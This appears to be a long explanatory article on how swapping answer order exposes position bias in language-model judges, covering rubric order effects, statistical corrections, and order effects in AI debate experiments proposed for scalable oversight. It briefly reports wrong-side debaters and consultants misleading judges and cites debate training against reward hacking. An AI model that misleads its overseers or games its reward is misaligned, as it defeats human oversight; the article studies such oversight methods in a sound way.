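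Newer models still change their verdicts when the answers are swapped. Norman and colleagues measured flip rates for 16 judges in March and April 2026. The median was 9% on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, and 17% on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12.7% on MT-Bench to 38.0% on JudgeBench, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped only a little more than half as often on JudgeBench as on MT-Bench. This may be because a strong judge can work out which answer to a maths problem is right, so a pair that seems close to a weaker judge doesn't seem close to a strong one.

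In these two studies, the rate for GPT-4o-mini alone ranges from 12.7% to 50.2%, so a figure for a model's position bias is hard to interpret without a description of the answer pairs.

### Why the estimates disagree

The closeness of the answers doesn't fully explain position bias. Claude Haiku 4.5 looks nearly unbiased in Norman and colleagues' results, where slot A's share of wins was within 0.041 of one half. But in *BayesJudge*, it chose the second slot in both orders in 794 comparisons and the first slot in both orders in only one. On the same comparisons, DeepSeek V4 Flash chose the second slot in both orders 68 times and the first slot in both orders 38 times.

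The judges in *BayesJudge* had to answer with a single letter, so they could not compare the texts in writing first, while Norman and colleagues recorded reasoning along with each verdict. The material also differed, since each *BayesJudge* comparison was between two summaries of the same news article, which may have been hard to tell apart. Neither study varied one of these factors while holding the other fixed, so the cause remains uncertain.

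Different judges can favour different slots on the same prompts. In tests by Gondara and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek leaned towards slot B, and Nemotron towards slot A. The researchers then removed the slot effect and compared each judge's remaining preferences with quality scores from GPT-4. The correlation was 0.44 for DeepSeek, 0.37 for Qwen and 0.10 for Nemotron. Swapping the answers corrects Nemotron's slot bias, but its remaining preferences have little to do with quality as scored by GPT-4.

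Tests with identical answers add to the disagreement because they can miss position bias. Qwen returned a tie in 99.6% of these tests but had the same bias as DeepSeek when the answers differed. Soumik's finding that position bias is now negligible came from a test with identical answers, run between April and June 2025.

Soumik's own MT-Bench results suggest otherwise. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked slot A 214 times in the first order, and 34 of those wins became ties because it didn't choose the same answer again after the swap. Only 8 of its 174 wins for slot B became ties.

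| Judge | Slot A wins lost after the swap | Slot B wins lost after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 of 214 | 8 of 174 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28 of 212 | 6 of 171 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 of 161 | 11 of 141 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30 of 205 | 23 of 181 |

These four judges failed to confirm between 9% and 14% of their winners, and all four lost more wins in slot A than in slot B. GPT-4o shows the same pattern, but nine of its results are missing. The judges apparently favoured the first slot slightly when the answers differed.

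Using identical answers still can't fully explain the disagreement with Norman and colleagues. On their scale, these counts correspond to a bias of roughly 0.03 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, well below their figure of 0.125 on the same benchmark. The prompts may have been worded differently, or Google may have updated the model between the two studies.

### Longer lists and rubrics

With more than two answers, a single swap isn't enough. Shi and colleagues asked four judges to pick the best of three answers and rotated the list so that each answer came first once. They counted a judge as consistent only if it picked the same answer in all three orders. Consistency fell from 0.82 with pairs to 0.67 with lists for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 0.70 to 0.34 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some of this fall comes from the stricter test, since a judge choosing at random would be consistent on half the pairs but on only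 one in nine lists of three.

Scoring each answer separately removes any order between them, but it can give quite different results from comparing them directly. On the hard pairs in Feng and colleagues' experiment, each of the 13 judges gave separate scores that matched its own pairwise verdicts at most 41.5% of the time.

Order effects can also occur when a judge scores one answer at a time. These judges often use a rubric, a list of possible scores with a description of each, and the order of that list can affect the score. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested six open models with a five-point rubric. They used ten orders, made by rotating 1-2-3-4-5 and its reverse, so that each score appeared twice in every place. Without a position effect, the judges would have chosen each place 20% of the time. When grading news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose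 the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first option, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%.

Xu and colleagues found a further order effect in prompts that ask for several scores at once, such as one for coherence and one for relevance. The order of the criteria had a significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. In the most extreme case, moving a criterion within the list changed its average score by 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

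Five options can appear in 120 orders and nine in 362,880, but evaluators need only a few of them. Xu and colleagues measured how much averaging over ten orders improved the judges' agreement with human ratings. Averaging over three orders gave 70% of that improvement, and five gave 87%. Repeating the usual order ten times gave only 8%, because the judges made nearly the same mistake each time.

These figures are close to what simple statistics would predict. If each order adds its own independent error, averaging over *K* orders leaves 1/*K* of the error variance. Three orders remove 67% of it, five remove 80% and ten remove 90%. Three orders therefore achieve 74% of the reduction that ten do, and five achieve 89%. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of possible orders, so a few can approximate the average over all 120 or 362,880.

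The orders don't have to be balanced. Xu and colleagues found no detectable difference between ten balanced orders and ten random ones in 10 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, and the differences in the other two were small.

Averaging over orders significantly improved the correlation with human ratings in 8 of the 12 combinations, mainly for judges with a strong bias. Its effect on rankings was more widespread. When a judge scored four answers to the same prompt, switching from the usual order to the average over ten orders changed the top-rated answer on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. This included GPT-OSS-120B, which has almost no overall preference for any place in the list. The model's errors cancel across many answers, but the choice of the best answer to a single question still depends on the order.

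### Changing the prompt

Telling the judge to ignore the order takes less computation than having it judge both orders. Xu and colleagues tested this instruction and several other prompt changes, measuring how strongly the judges' choices depended on an option's place in the list.

| Change to the prompt | Position effect compared with the original prompt |
|---|---|
| Tell the judge to ignore the order of the options | 1% smaller |
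| Ask for a step-by-step check | 8% smaller |
| Add worked examples for both ends of the scale | 34% smaller |
| Describe the options in prose instead of a list | 21% larger |

Telling the judge to ignore the order made practically no difference. The bias was significant in 11 of the 12 combinations of judge and dataset without the instruction, and in all 12 with it. Describing the options in prose made the bias worse. Only the worked examples reduced it much, and two thirds of it remained.

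For pairs of answers, Feng and colleagues had more success when they asked the judge to write its own criteria once per question and apply them to every pair. This reduced inconsistency by 16.1%. They suspect that judges otherwise change their standards from one pair to the next. Longer reasoning also helped GPT-OSS-120B, the only model they tested it on. Xu and colleagues found no consistent benefit from longer reasoning when judges used rubrics. For GPT-OSS-20B, the bias fell sharply from low to medium reasoning effort but rose again at high effort.

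Soumik combined the swap with a prompt that asked for both reasoning and scores on five criteria. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with the human labels rose to 69.5%, from 58.8% with the swap alone, and its ties fell from 131 to 50. Soumik attributes this to the better prompt making Claude's verdicts more consistent across the two orders, but the tie counts support that only weakly. With the simple prompt, Claude called 98 ties before the swap, and the swap added 33. With a prompt that asked only for reasoning, it called 14 ties without a swap. If it also called about 14 with the combined prompt before the swap, the swap added about 36. Most of the fall in ties would then come from Claude being more willing to name a winner even before the swap.

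Fine-tuning a judge or using several judges can also reduce inconsistency, but the swap is still necessary. On the hard pairs, M-Prometheus-7B, a model fine-tuned for judging, was inconsistent 52.8% of the time, compared with 81.5% for its base model. But another fine-tuned judge, JudgeLRM-3B, was inconsistent more often than its base model (75.7% compared with 68.7%). A panel of three strong models was inconsistent on 24.5% of the hard pairs, only slightly less than its best member, at 25.0%.

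### Estimating the slot effect

An evaluator can also estimate the bias and subtract it, rather than average it away. *BayesJudge* does this with a statistical model that gives each pair a strength of preference *θ* for one of its answers and each judge a position bias *β*. These work like *q* and *b* on the log-odds scale, except that both are doubled. The log-odds of choosing that answer are 2*θ* + 2*β* when it comes first and 2*θ* − 2*β* when it comes second. A third parameter allows for ties but doesn't affect these odds. A single verdict gives little information about *θ* or *β*, but *β* is the same for all of a judge's comparisons, so the estimate of *β* becomes more precise as verdicts accumulate.

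The estimated *β* was −0.11 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. For two equally good summaries, these values put the odds of choosing the second slot over the first at about 1.25 to 1, 3 to 1 and 110 to 1. The statistical model also predicted new data better when it included position bias, giving the human and machine judgments of a new pair about 14% higher probability on average than a version that assumed no bias.

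A single pair of models must be judged in both orders, because one order reveals only the sum of *θ* and *β*. In a tournament, one order per pair can be enough. Suppose that models X, Y and Z answer many questions, with X in slot A against Y, Y in slot A against Z, and Z in slot A against X. The judge picks slot A 73% of the time in the first two matches and 38% in the third, which gives log-odds of about 1, 1 and −0.5. Each is the difference in strength between the two models plus the advantage of slot A. When the three log-odds are added, the differences in strength cancel, since (X − Y) + (Y − Z) + (Z − X) = 0. The total of 1.5 is therefore three times the slot advantage, so the advantage is 0.5. Without it, X would beat Y 62% of the time instead of 73%.

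DIAL, the model that Cai and colleagues fit to language-model judges, is one of these paired-comparison models with a term for the slot. Such models need fewer judgments and avoid a problem that Cai and colleagues point out with averaging probabilities, which understates the favourite's lead.

These models rely on a stronger assumption than judging every pair in both orders does. They work best when a judge's bias is the same for every pair, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's bias differed between two benchmarks. If an evaluator fits one slot effect to a mixture of tasks, the correction will be too large for some tasks and too small for others. Judging every pair in both orders allows the bias to vary between pairs, as long as each slot helps or hurts both answers in a pair equally.

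### Making order irrelevant inside the model

A more radical solution changes how the model processes the prompt. In most language models, each word can draw only on the words before it, so the model can use the first answer when processing the second, but not the reverse. The model also encodes the distance between words, and one answer is always closer to where the verdict begins.

PINE, a method that Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2025), changes both of these features without retraining the model. It lets each answer draw on the other, so that neither has to be read first. It then assigns the answers positions based on how much attention the model gives them, regardless of their order in the prompt. Swapping the answers leaves the calculation the same, so the verdict can't change.

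Shi and colleagues point out that methods of this kind require access to the model's internals. An evaluator can use them with open models such as Llama but not with GPT or Claude, which outsiders can only prompt. Swapping the answers remains the practical choice for those judges.

A judge that always gives the same verdict in both orders may still be responding to the wrong things. Soumik showed five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one formatted with headings, bullet points and bold text. Averaged over both orders, four of the judges chose the formatted answer more often than the plain one, by 40 to 76 percentage points. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four preferred the formatted answer 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human readers. Swapping the answers can't reveal this preference, because the formatting moves with the answer.

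## Debates whose transcripts can be swapped

In an AI debate, two language models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do decides which answer is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the idea in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A judge who couldn't work out the answer alone might still recognize the better argument, if lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. Researchers now also use debate to train models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), extra rounds of debate helped more when the judge was weaker.

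One side has to come first in a debate transcript, so position bias can affect the judge's verdict just as it does when a judge compares two answers. Two answers can be swapped because neither refers to the other, but debaters respond to each other, so whether their speeches can be swapped depends on what each debater had read before writing.

### Why simultaneous speeches can trade places

In a simultaneous debate, each side writes its speech for a round after reading only the earlier rounds. The transcript of a three-round debate between X and Y can take two forms.

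| | Original order | Swapped order |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | X1, Y1 | Y1, X1 |
| Round 2 | X2, Y2 | Y2, X2 |
| Round 3 | X3, Y3 | Y3, X3 |

Y2 may answer X1 but not X2, which Y hadn't seen when writing Y2. Every reply therefore comes after the speech it answers in both columns. If Y had read X1 before writing Y1, as in a sequential debate, the swapped transcript would open with a reply to a speech the judge hadn't read yet. With simultaneous speeches, however, neither side can answer what the other says in the last round.

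The speeches must also still make sense after the debaters' positions are swapped. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) kept names and the letters A and B out of the debaters' prompts, because a speech that attacked "Debater B" would attack the wrong side after the swap. They also showed each debater a transcript in which its own speeches came first, so both sides wrote as if they were speaking first and their words can't depend on the order the judge sees.

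Swapping the transcript doesn't work when the judge takes part in the debate. In some of the debates with human judges, the judge could comment after each round, and judges often refer to a debater by name or letter. Khan and colleagues had to rerun those debates in full to get the other order.

### A judge who can't read the story

Khan and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens (word pieces). The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. One debater defended the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. They debated for three rounds, with at most 150 words per speech. A program checked their quotations against the story and marked the accurate ones, and the judge was told to trust only those. Model judges saw every debate in both orders.

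The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. They also tested judges who saw only the question and the two answers.

| | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed more than half of the gap between that accuracy and the accuracy of guessing.

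The consultant argued for the right answer in half the cases and the wrong one in the other half, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%, the same as one who guessed. Human judges did much better, but consultants defending the wrong answer still misled them. In 74% of the consultancies that people judged wrongly, the judge had failed to get the consultant to reveal the key evidence, which an opposing debater would have had a reason to supply.

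Khan and colleagues made some models more persuasive by having them draft each speech up to 32 times and letting another model pick the most convincing draft. Judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, but they became more accurate as debaters did, because the extra skill helped the side with the correct answer more than the other side.

### Swapping positions and swapping sides

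Khan and colleagues used two swaps. In a position swap, the judge reads the same speeches with the two sides' places in the transcript switched, so only a new judgment is needed. In a side swap, the debaters exchange answers, so the one who defended the correct answer now defends the wrong one, which requires a new debate.

The two swaps remove different effects. Suppose that debater 1 is better than debater 2 by *d*, that defending the correct answer gives an advantage of *e*, and that the judge's bias towards the debater who appears first is worth *b*. The last column uses invented values of 1, 2 and 3 points for *d*, *e* and *b*.

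| Debater 1's answer | Debater 1's place | Debater 1's lead | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | First | *d* + *e* + *b* | 6 |
| Correct | Second | *d* + *e* − *b* | 0 |
| Wrong | First | *d* − *e* + *b* | 2 |
| Wrong | Second | *d* − *e* − *b* | −4 |

A position swap averages the first two rows and gives 3, or *d* + *e*, which contains no position bias but still includes the advantage of having the correct answer. A side swap alone averages the first and third rows and gives 4, or *d* + *b*. Only the average of all four rows gives the difference in skill, 1.

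Researchers who want to rank debaters therefore need both swaps. Those who want to know whether debate leads judges to the truth need to measure *e*, which a side swap would cancel. To measure *e*, Khan and colleagues had copies of the same model debate each other, so that *d* was zero, and used only the position swap.

The table assumes that arguing for the correct answer helps every debater equally. In a tournament between 20 debaters, it helped the more persuasive ones more. The average over both sides is still a fair way to rank debaters, but it doesn't show how well each debater would do on a given side.

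The position swap also changes an answer's letter, its place in the list and whether it is defended first or second, because Debater A always speaks first in these transcripts and defends answer A, which is listed first. A judge might favour answer A for any of these reasons. Averaging over the swap removes all three preferences but can't separate them. To isolate the effect of speaking order, researchers would have to change the order of the speeches while keeping the letters and the list the same. The letter or the list may matter a good deal, since GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions, always chose answer A when Khan and colleagues tried it as a judge.

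### Confident reversals

Among the model judges, GPT-3.5-Turbo had the largest position bias. People reading debates had little, about as much as GPT-4-Turbo. The human figure is less direct because each person saw a newly generated debate in one random order, so the comparison is between different transcripts. Khan and colleagues used a Latin square to decide which questions each person would judge by debate and which by consultancy.

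They expected GPT-4-Turbo's confidence to be near 50% whenever its verdict depended on the order. It was less confident on average in those cases, but in "25% of the total cases" it reversed its verdict and was still over 98% confident.

Khan and colleagues don't say what the quarter is a fraction of. They probably mean the reversed verdicts, because the figure comes from a comparison of confidence when the verdict reversed and when it didn't. If they mean all cases, the problem is much more common. The 76% accuracy doesn't settle which they mean. A reversed verdict is right in one order and wrong in the other, so even if the verdict reversed in a quarter of the debates, the judge could reach 76% by being right on 85% of the rest.

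A judge's high confidence in one order doesn't guarantee the same verdict in the other. Averaging the confidence across the two orders can also be misleading. A judge who gives an answer a 98% chance in one order and a 2% chance in the other averages 50%, the same as a judge who is undecided both times.

### Whether judging twice is worth the cost

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) questions whether each debate needs to be judged in both orders. It found that position bias was common and was stronger in debate than in the other formats it tested. But judging both orders didn't change how often judges chose each position on average, and only made that average less variable. It therefore suggests putting the answers in a random order and judging once, which halves the number of judgments.

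This is reasonable if only the average accuracy matters. But as with pairs of answers, a single judgment can't show which verdicts would have reversed if the transcript had been swapped.

Judging a debate one more time may also add little computation compared with generating the debate. In Khan and colleagues' main experiment, the debaters wrote at least 16 drafts of each speech, so a debate of six speeches required at least 96 drafts.

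Swapping the order can often change a judge's decisions even when the judge has no clear preference for either position. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models as judges of legal disputes and found significant position bias in eight of them. GPT-5.1 with low reasoning effort chose the first party in 52.6% of trials, which was not significantly different from half. Yet reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed its decision in 13.8% of trials. The changes went in both directions and partly cancelled out.

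### Human judges and small models

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used simultaneous debates on ten scientific and technical topics, including nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Each topic had ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair for three rounds, with up to 100 words per speech. Each of the 100 debates had a transcript in each order, for 200 in total. Judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate.

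These judges had no program to check quotations. In one debate, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The debater defending it pointed out that Concorde was flying passengers by 1976. The other side denied that anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft and argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

The study collected 507 human judgments over five experiments. In the main one, 92 people each read a single debate and judged it alone. The researchers made sure that about half of them started with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never been developed. Accuracy rose from 41% before the debate to 58% afterwards, as 19 people switched to the true statement and 4 switched away from it. Among people who started with a false belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%.

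Consultancy, in which a person talks to a single persuader, didn't improve accuracy. Among 80 people, accuracy went from 51% to 49%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The final accuracy of 58% is far below the 88% in Khan and colleagues' experiment. This may be partly because so many people began with a false belief. The lack of checked quotations probably mattered too. Khan and colleagues had warned that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right.

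Carro and colleagues don't report the human results separately for the two orders. The improvement is therefore an average, and it could have been larger in one order than in the other. With 92 people, each order would have only about 46, enough to detect a large order effect but not a moderate one.

Among the larger model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Three small open models all did worse on average after the debate, but only Gemma 3 4B's drop was significant.

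The researchers also balanced the order of comments when panels of models discussed a debate before giving a final verdict. The members' first comments appeared in one order and their second in reverse, like the ABBA sequence in psychology experiments. In a panel of three, each member had the same average place, but one made both the first and the last comment. The researchers randomly assigned places to members with true and false beliefs so that this advantage wouldn't consistently help either side.

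### An average of two opposite results

The small models show a large order effect that is not visible in the averages. Carro and colleagues told the judge in its instructions that it held the true belief about the general topic in some tests, and gave it no belief in others. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Judge | Belief given | Before the debate | Correct side first | Correct side second | Average after the debate |
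|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | True | 81.0 | 86.5 | 53.5 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | True | 81.5 | 89.6 | 58.6 | 74.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | True | 77.0 | 94.8 | 29.3 | 62.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 74.4 | 83.3 | 42.4 | 62.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | None | 72.3 | 67.7 | 27.3 | 47.5 |

Debate raised the accuracy of Llama with a true belief by 5.5 points when the correct side came first and lowered it by 27.5 points when the correct side came second. Averaged over both orders, accuracy fell by 11 points. Qwen and Gemma with a true belief followed the same pattern, and Gemma's accuracy ended far below chance when the correct side came second.

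In the last row, by contrast, Gemma's accuracy fell in both orders. It chose the first side 67.7% of the time when that side was correct and 72.7% of the time when it was wrong. Before the debate, Gemma had answered nearly three quarters of the questions correctly. Afterwards, it usually chose the first side, whether or not that side was correct.

Judges with a false belief also did better when the correct side came first. Llama's accuracy rose from 25.2% to 45.8% in that order, but its average over both orders was 32.5%, so it must have fallen to about 19% in the other. Qwen's accuracy fell in both orders, from 44.7% to 21.9% in one and 5.1% in the other, so its average at least showed the direction of the change in each order.

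Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant order effect. With a true belief, it was right 90.9% of the time when the correct side came first and 96.0% of the time when the correct side came second. Its average of 93.4% describes both orders well.

### Why each order should be reported

In real use, nobody knows which side is correct, so nobody can deliberately put it first. The average is therefore the right estimate of how accurate a judge will be on one debate in a random order. But it's of little use for working out what went wrong or what might help.

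With no belief, Llama scored 83.3% in one order and 42.4% in the other, so it must have reversed its verdict on at least 41% of the debates when the speeches were swapped. A swap would therefore reveal many of its unreliable verdicts. A judge that scored 62.8% in each order and never reversed a verdict would have the same average as Llama, but its mistakes would be about the arguments, and swapping the speeches would not help.

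If all of Llama's reversals favoured the first side, it would have been right in both orders on 42.4% of the debates and wrong in both on 16.7%. If researchers kept only the verdicts that were the same in both orders, 72% of those would be right, compared with 63% for the judge that never reverses, but 41% of the debates would have no verdict. The 72% is also slightly below Llama's accuracy before the debate, so discarding the reversals wouldn't show that debate had helped.

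A report on a debate experiment should therefore give the accuracy in each order, the average accuracy and the share of verdicts that reversed. The share of reversals is needed because reversals in opposite directions can cancel out in the accuracy figures, as some did for GPT-5.1 in the legal disputes.

Reporting each order also makes it easier to compare studies. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) looked at the effect of whether the correct debater spoke first in debates about Covid-19 and climate change. The order affected GPT-4o more than Qwen2.5 7B, which showed relatively little bias. In Carro and colleagues' debates, the same Qwen model lost 31 points of accuracy when the correct side moved from first to second, even with a true belief. They also note that their earlier study found a bias towards the second speaker, in debates where that speaker could reply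 to the first.

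## Debates in which speaking order changes the arguments

If both sides write their speeches simultaneously, researchers can swap the order of the finished texts. In a sequential debate, the second speech may answer the first, so researchers have to run the debate again with the other side opening.

Rerunning a debate with the speaking order swapped will produce different arguments. Suppose X opens by arguing that a drug is safe because a trial found no side effects, and Y replies that the trial lasted only a week. If Y opens instead, Y has nothing to criticise yet, and X might not mention the trial when replying. Comparing the two runs therefore measures the combined effect of the judge's preference for the first or second speaker, the chance to reply, and any change in what the two sides say. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) calls this the total effect of speaking order.

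Rerunning a debate also adds chance variation, because language models usually write with some randomness. The result can change even if the same side opens both times, so a single changed verdict is weak evidence that order mattered. Researchers have to compare win rates over many debates.

### An advantage for the second debater

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) reports sequential and simultaneous debates on 145 questions with no agreed answer. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time. Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) debated one another in all six pairings, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the winner. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words.

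In the sequential format, each pair of models debated every question twice, with each model opening once, for a total of 290 debates per pairing. If order made no difference, the second debater would win about 145 of them, and would win more than 162 only about 2% of the time. In five of the six pairings, the second debater won far more often than chance could explain. The second debater's lead was smaller when o3 debated Gemini. o3 won that pairing by 76% to 24%, so perhaps few of the debates were close enough for order to decide the winner.

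Carro and colleagues point to two advantages of going second. When each debater has three turns, the second can answer all three of the opener's speeches, while the opener can answer only two of the second's. The second debater also gives the last speech, which the opener cannot rebut.

But the second debater may also have had the easier side to defend. In each sequential debate, the opener chose its side after reading a description written to suggest that the judge disagreed with the model's own view, and openers often switched to the side that judge would favor. The real judge had no such views and had instructions to be objective. Since the models were less persuasive when they argued against their own earlier answers, openers that switched may have put themselves at a disadvantage. Rerunning the debate doesn't correct this, because whichever model opened made the choice.

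The side a model defended clearly had a large effect on the verdict. On average, 86% of the judge's sequential verdicts on a question favoured the same side, regardless of which models were debating. If the second debater had defended each side equally often, it could have won at most 64% of the debates, made up of the 50% in which it had the judge's preferred side and the 14% in which the verdict went the other way. Separating the effect of order from that of side would require four debates per pairing and question, with each model speaking first and second on each side.

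The models' ranking also changed with the format. Carro and colleagues rated them on the Elo scale, which is used in chess to predict results. By these ratings, GPT-4o should beat Gemini in 58% of simultaneous debates but only 49% of sequential ones. Some models may be better at replying than others, although the two formats also differed in how the models got their sides. A sequential contest therefore isn't equivalent to a simultaneous one, even if each model opens equally often.

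### An advantage for the first speaker

Xu, Hooi and Qiao found the opposite advantage in a different kind of debate. Three models worked on a multiple-choice question together, and each could change its answer whenever it spoke. The majority's choice in the fourth and final round became the team's answer, with no outside judge.

Each team had one strong model and two copies of a weaker one. The strong model spoke either before or after both weaker ones. The researchers tested ten combinations of models on about 200 questions from each of four benchmarks.

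The strong model's influence is the share of questions on which the team chose the strong model's answer. Only questions where the strong and weak models had given different answers when working alone, and where the team then settled on one of those two answers, are counted.

| Benchmark | Influence, strong model first | Influence, strong model last | Team accuracy, strong model first | Team accuracy, strong model last |
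|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 82% | 63% | 75.0% | 73.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 75% | 54% | 60.7% | 58.6% |
| SuperGPQA (285 graduate disciplines) | 81% | 45% | 54.0% | 49.3% |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 81% | 73% | 85.5% | 84.0% |
| Average | 80% | 59% | 68.8% | 66.4% |

Going first raised the strong model's influence by 21 percentage points on average, with an increase in all 40 combinations of team and benchmark. Accuracy rose by only 2.3 points on average and fell in 8 of the 40. The influence measure covers only about 45% of questions, so a 21-point gain means the strong model's answer prevailed on an additional 9% or so of all questions. On some of those, the weak models had been right or both answers were wrong.

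One question asked what engineers use to choose the dimensions of a key, the piece of metal that locks a gear to a shaft. Working alone, the strong model correctly chose the diameter of the shaft. In the debate, two weak models spoke first and chose the thickness of the key, and the strong model immediately agreed without mentioning the shaft. The researchers then told it to challenge others' reasoning and resist changing its answer. It argued for the shaft diameter, and both weak models switched to that answer in the next round.

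Across all the teams, that instruction raised accuracy with the strong model last from 66.4% to 68.1%, almost as high as when the strong model went first. When the researchers also told the weak models to be accommodating, the strong model's influence rose further, but accuracy fell to 67.2%. The weak models did contribute something, since even the teams with the strong model last did better than the strong model alone, which scored 62.3%.

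Speaking first may not account for all of the 21 points. A strong model that speaks last is also often outnumbered, because before its first answer it is given the answers of two copies of the same weak model, which will often agree. In every team, the strong model was one of two Gemini models, so other strong models might be swayed more or less easily.

### Why the advantage can change sides

Carro and colleagues ran debates in which debaters could not concede, so an opening speech couldn't win over the opponent. The judge decided only after reading everything. Speaking last was therefore the best position, because the last speaker could answer the other side without facing a reply.

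When three debaters vote on the answer themselves, they are also the audience. The first speaker addresses the other two before they have committed to an answer, and may persuade them before they offer an alternative. The last speaker's final speech can't change any votes, because the others have already given their final answers.

This explanation fits both results, but the studies differ in other ways. One used pairs of debaters on moral questions, and the other used teams of three on questions with right answers. A direct test would be to give the same transcripts to an outside judge and compare the judge's verdicts with the team's votes.

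Reordering finished texts can also have the opposite effect from rerunning a debate in a different order. *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (2025) had models write their views independently, then varied the order in which the debaters read them. Xu, Hooi and Qiao report that later views had more influence on the outcome. A model may therefore give more weight to what it reads last, yet lose influence by speaking last if it has already adopted another model's answer.

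An early advantage may fade in a long debate. Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, had models play a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral American, and tried all six speaking orders. Another model rated their attitudes after each round. On abortion, climate change and gun violence, all three characters leaned further right when the Republican opened and further left when the Democrat did. The shift appeared mainly in the opening statements and first rounds. By the closing statements, ten rounds later, attitudes were usually similar whether the neutral character or a partisan one had opened. For their main experiments, the researchers put the neutral character first, which prevented an early push in either direction, but the Democrat always spoke last.

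*Completing Missing Annotation* (Ban, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports hardly any order effect. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated whether a passage of text supported the answer to a search query, one starting from "relevant" and the other from "irrelevant". If they agreed within two rounds, their answer became the label. Otherwise, a person decided. Swapping which position came first changed only 22 of 676 labels (3.3%). Fourteen changed in one direction and eight in the other, a difference that could easily be chance.

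Ban and colleagues conclude that who speaks first makes no difference. This is encouraging for this labelling method, but it doesn't show that sequential debates are free of order effects. Their debates are closer to simultaneous ones, because both copies write each round after reading only the previous round. The swap changes which position the prompt lists first, and neither copy gets an extra chance to reply. The 676 labels also leave out the passages that went to a person, where order may matter most.

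### When a good verdict depends on the order

When a judge compares two finished answers, a verdict that changes with their order is a fault. In a sequential debate, a verdict that changes with speaking order may be justified, because a debater's choice of reply can reveal something that the reply doesn't state.

In *Debates and Decisions* (2001), the economists Glazer and Rubinstein asked students in Tel Aviv to imagine arguing that education had improved in most of the world's capitals. An opponent has just shown that it got worse in Bangkok. The student has equally good evidence of improvement in Mexico City, Manila, Cairo and Brussels, but has time to mention only one. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. For another group of 62 students, the opponent's example was Amsterdam, and 78% chose Brussels.

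When a debater answers evidence about Bangkok with evidence about another capital, the distance between the two cities should be irrelevant, because each capital counts equally. But Glazer and Rubinstein argue that preferring a nearby city isn't necessarily a fallacy. It can make sense when time is short, because a debater who answers with Brussels seems to admit that Manila would have supported the other side.

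Their model can be illustrated with two people arguing over which of two television channels is better, an example from another of their surveys. An expert has named the better channel for each of the five weekdays, and the right verdict is the channel that won on at least three. Both debaters know all five results, but the listener knows none. Debaters can't lie, and they can cite only days that their own channel won. The listener has time to hear about only two days.

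There are 32 possible sets of results, all equally likely. Glazer and Rubinstein worked out the fewest mistakes a listener could make under each format.

| Format | Fewest mistakes in 32 cases |
|---|---|
| One debater cites two days | 4 |
| Both debaters cite one day at the same time | 5 |
| One debater cites a day, then the other replies with a day | 3 |

The sequential format does best, but only if the listener judges a reply by the argument it answers. Under the following rule, which uses weekdays in place of Glazer and Rubinstein's numbers, the opener wins unless the other side gives one of the listed replies. The rule results in three mistakes.

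| The opener cites | Replies that win |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

Suppose channel A won Monday and channel B won Wednesday. If A's supporter opens with Monday and B's supporter replies with Wednesday, the listener decides for A. If B's supporter opens with Wednesday and A's supporter replies with Monday, the listener decides for B, despite having heard the same two facts.

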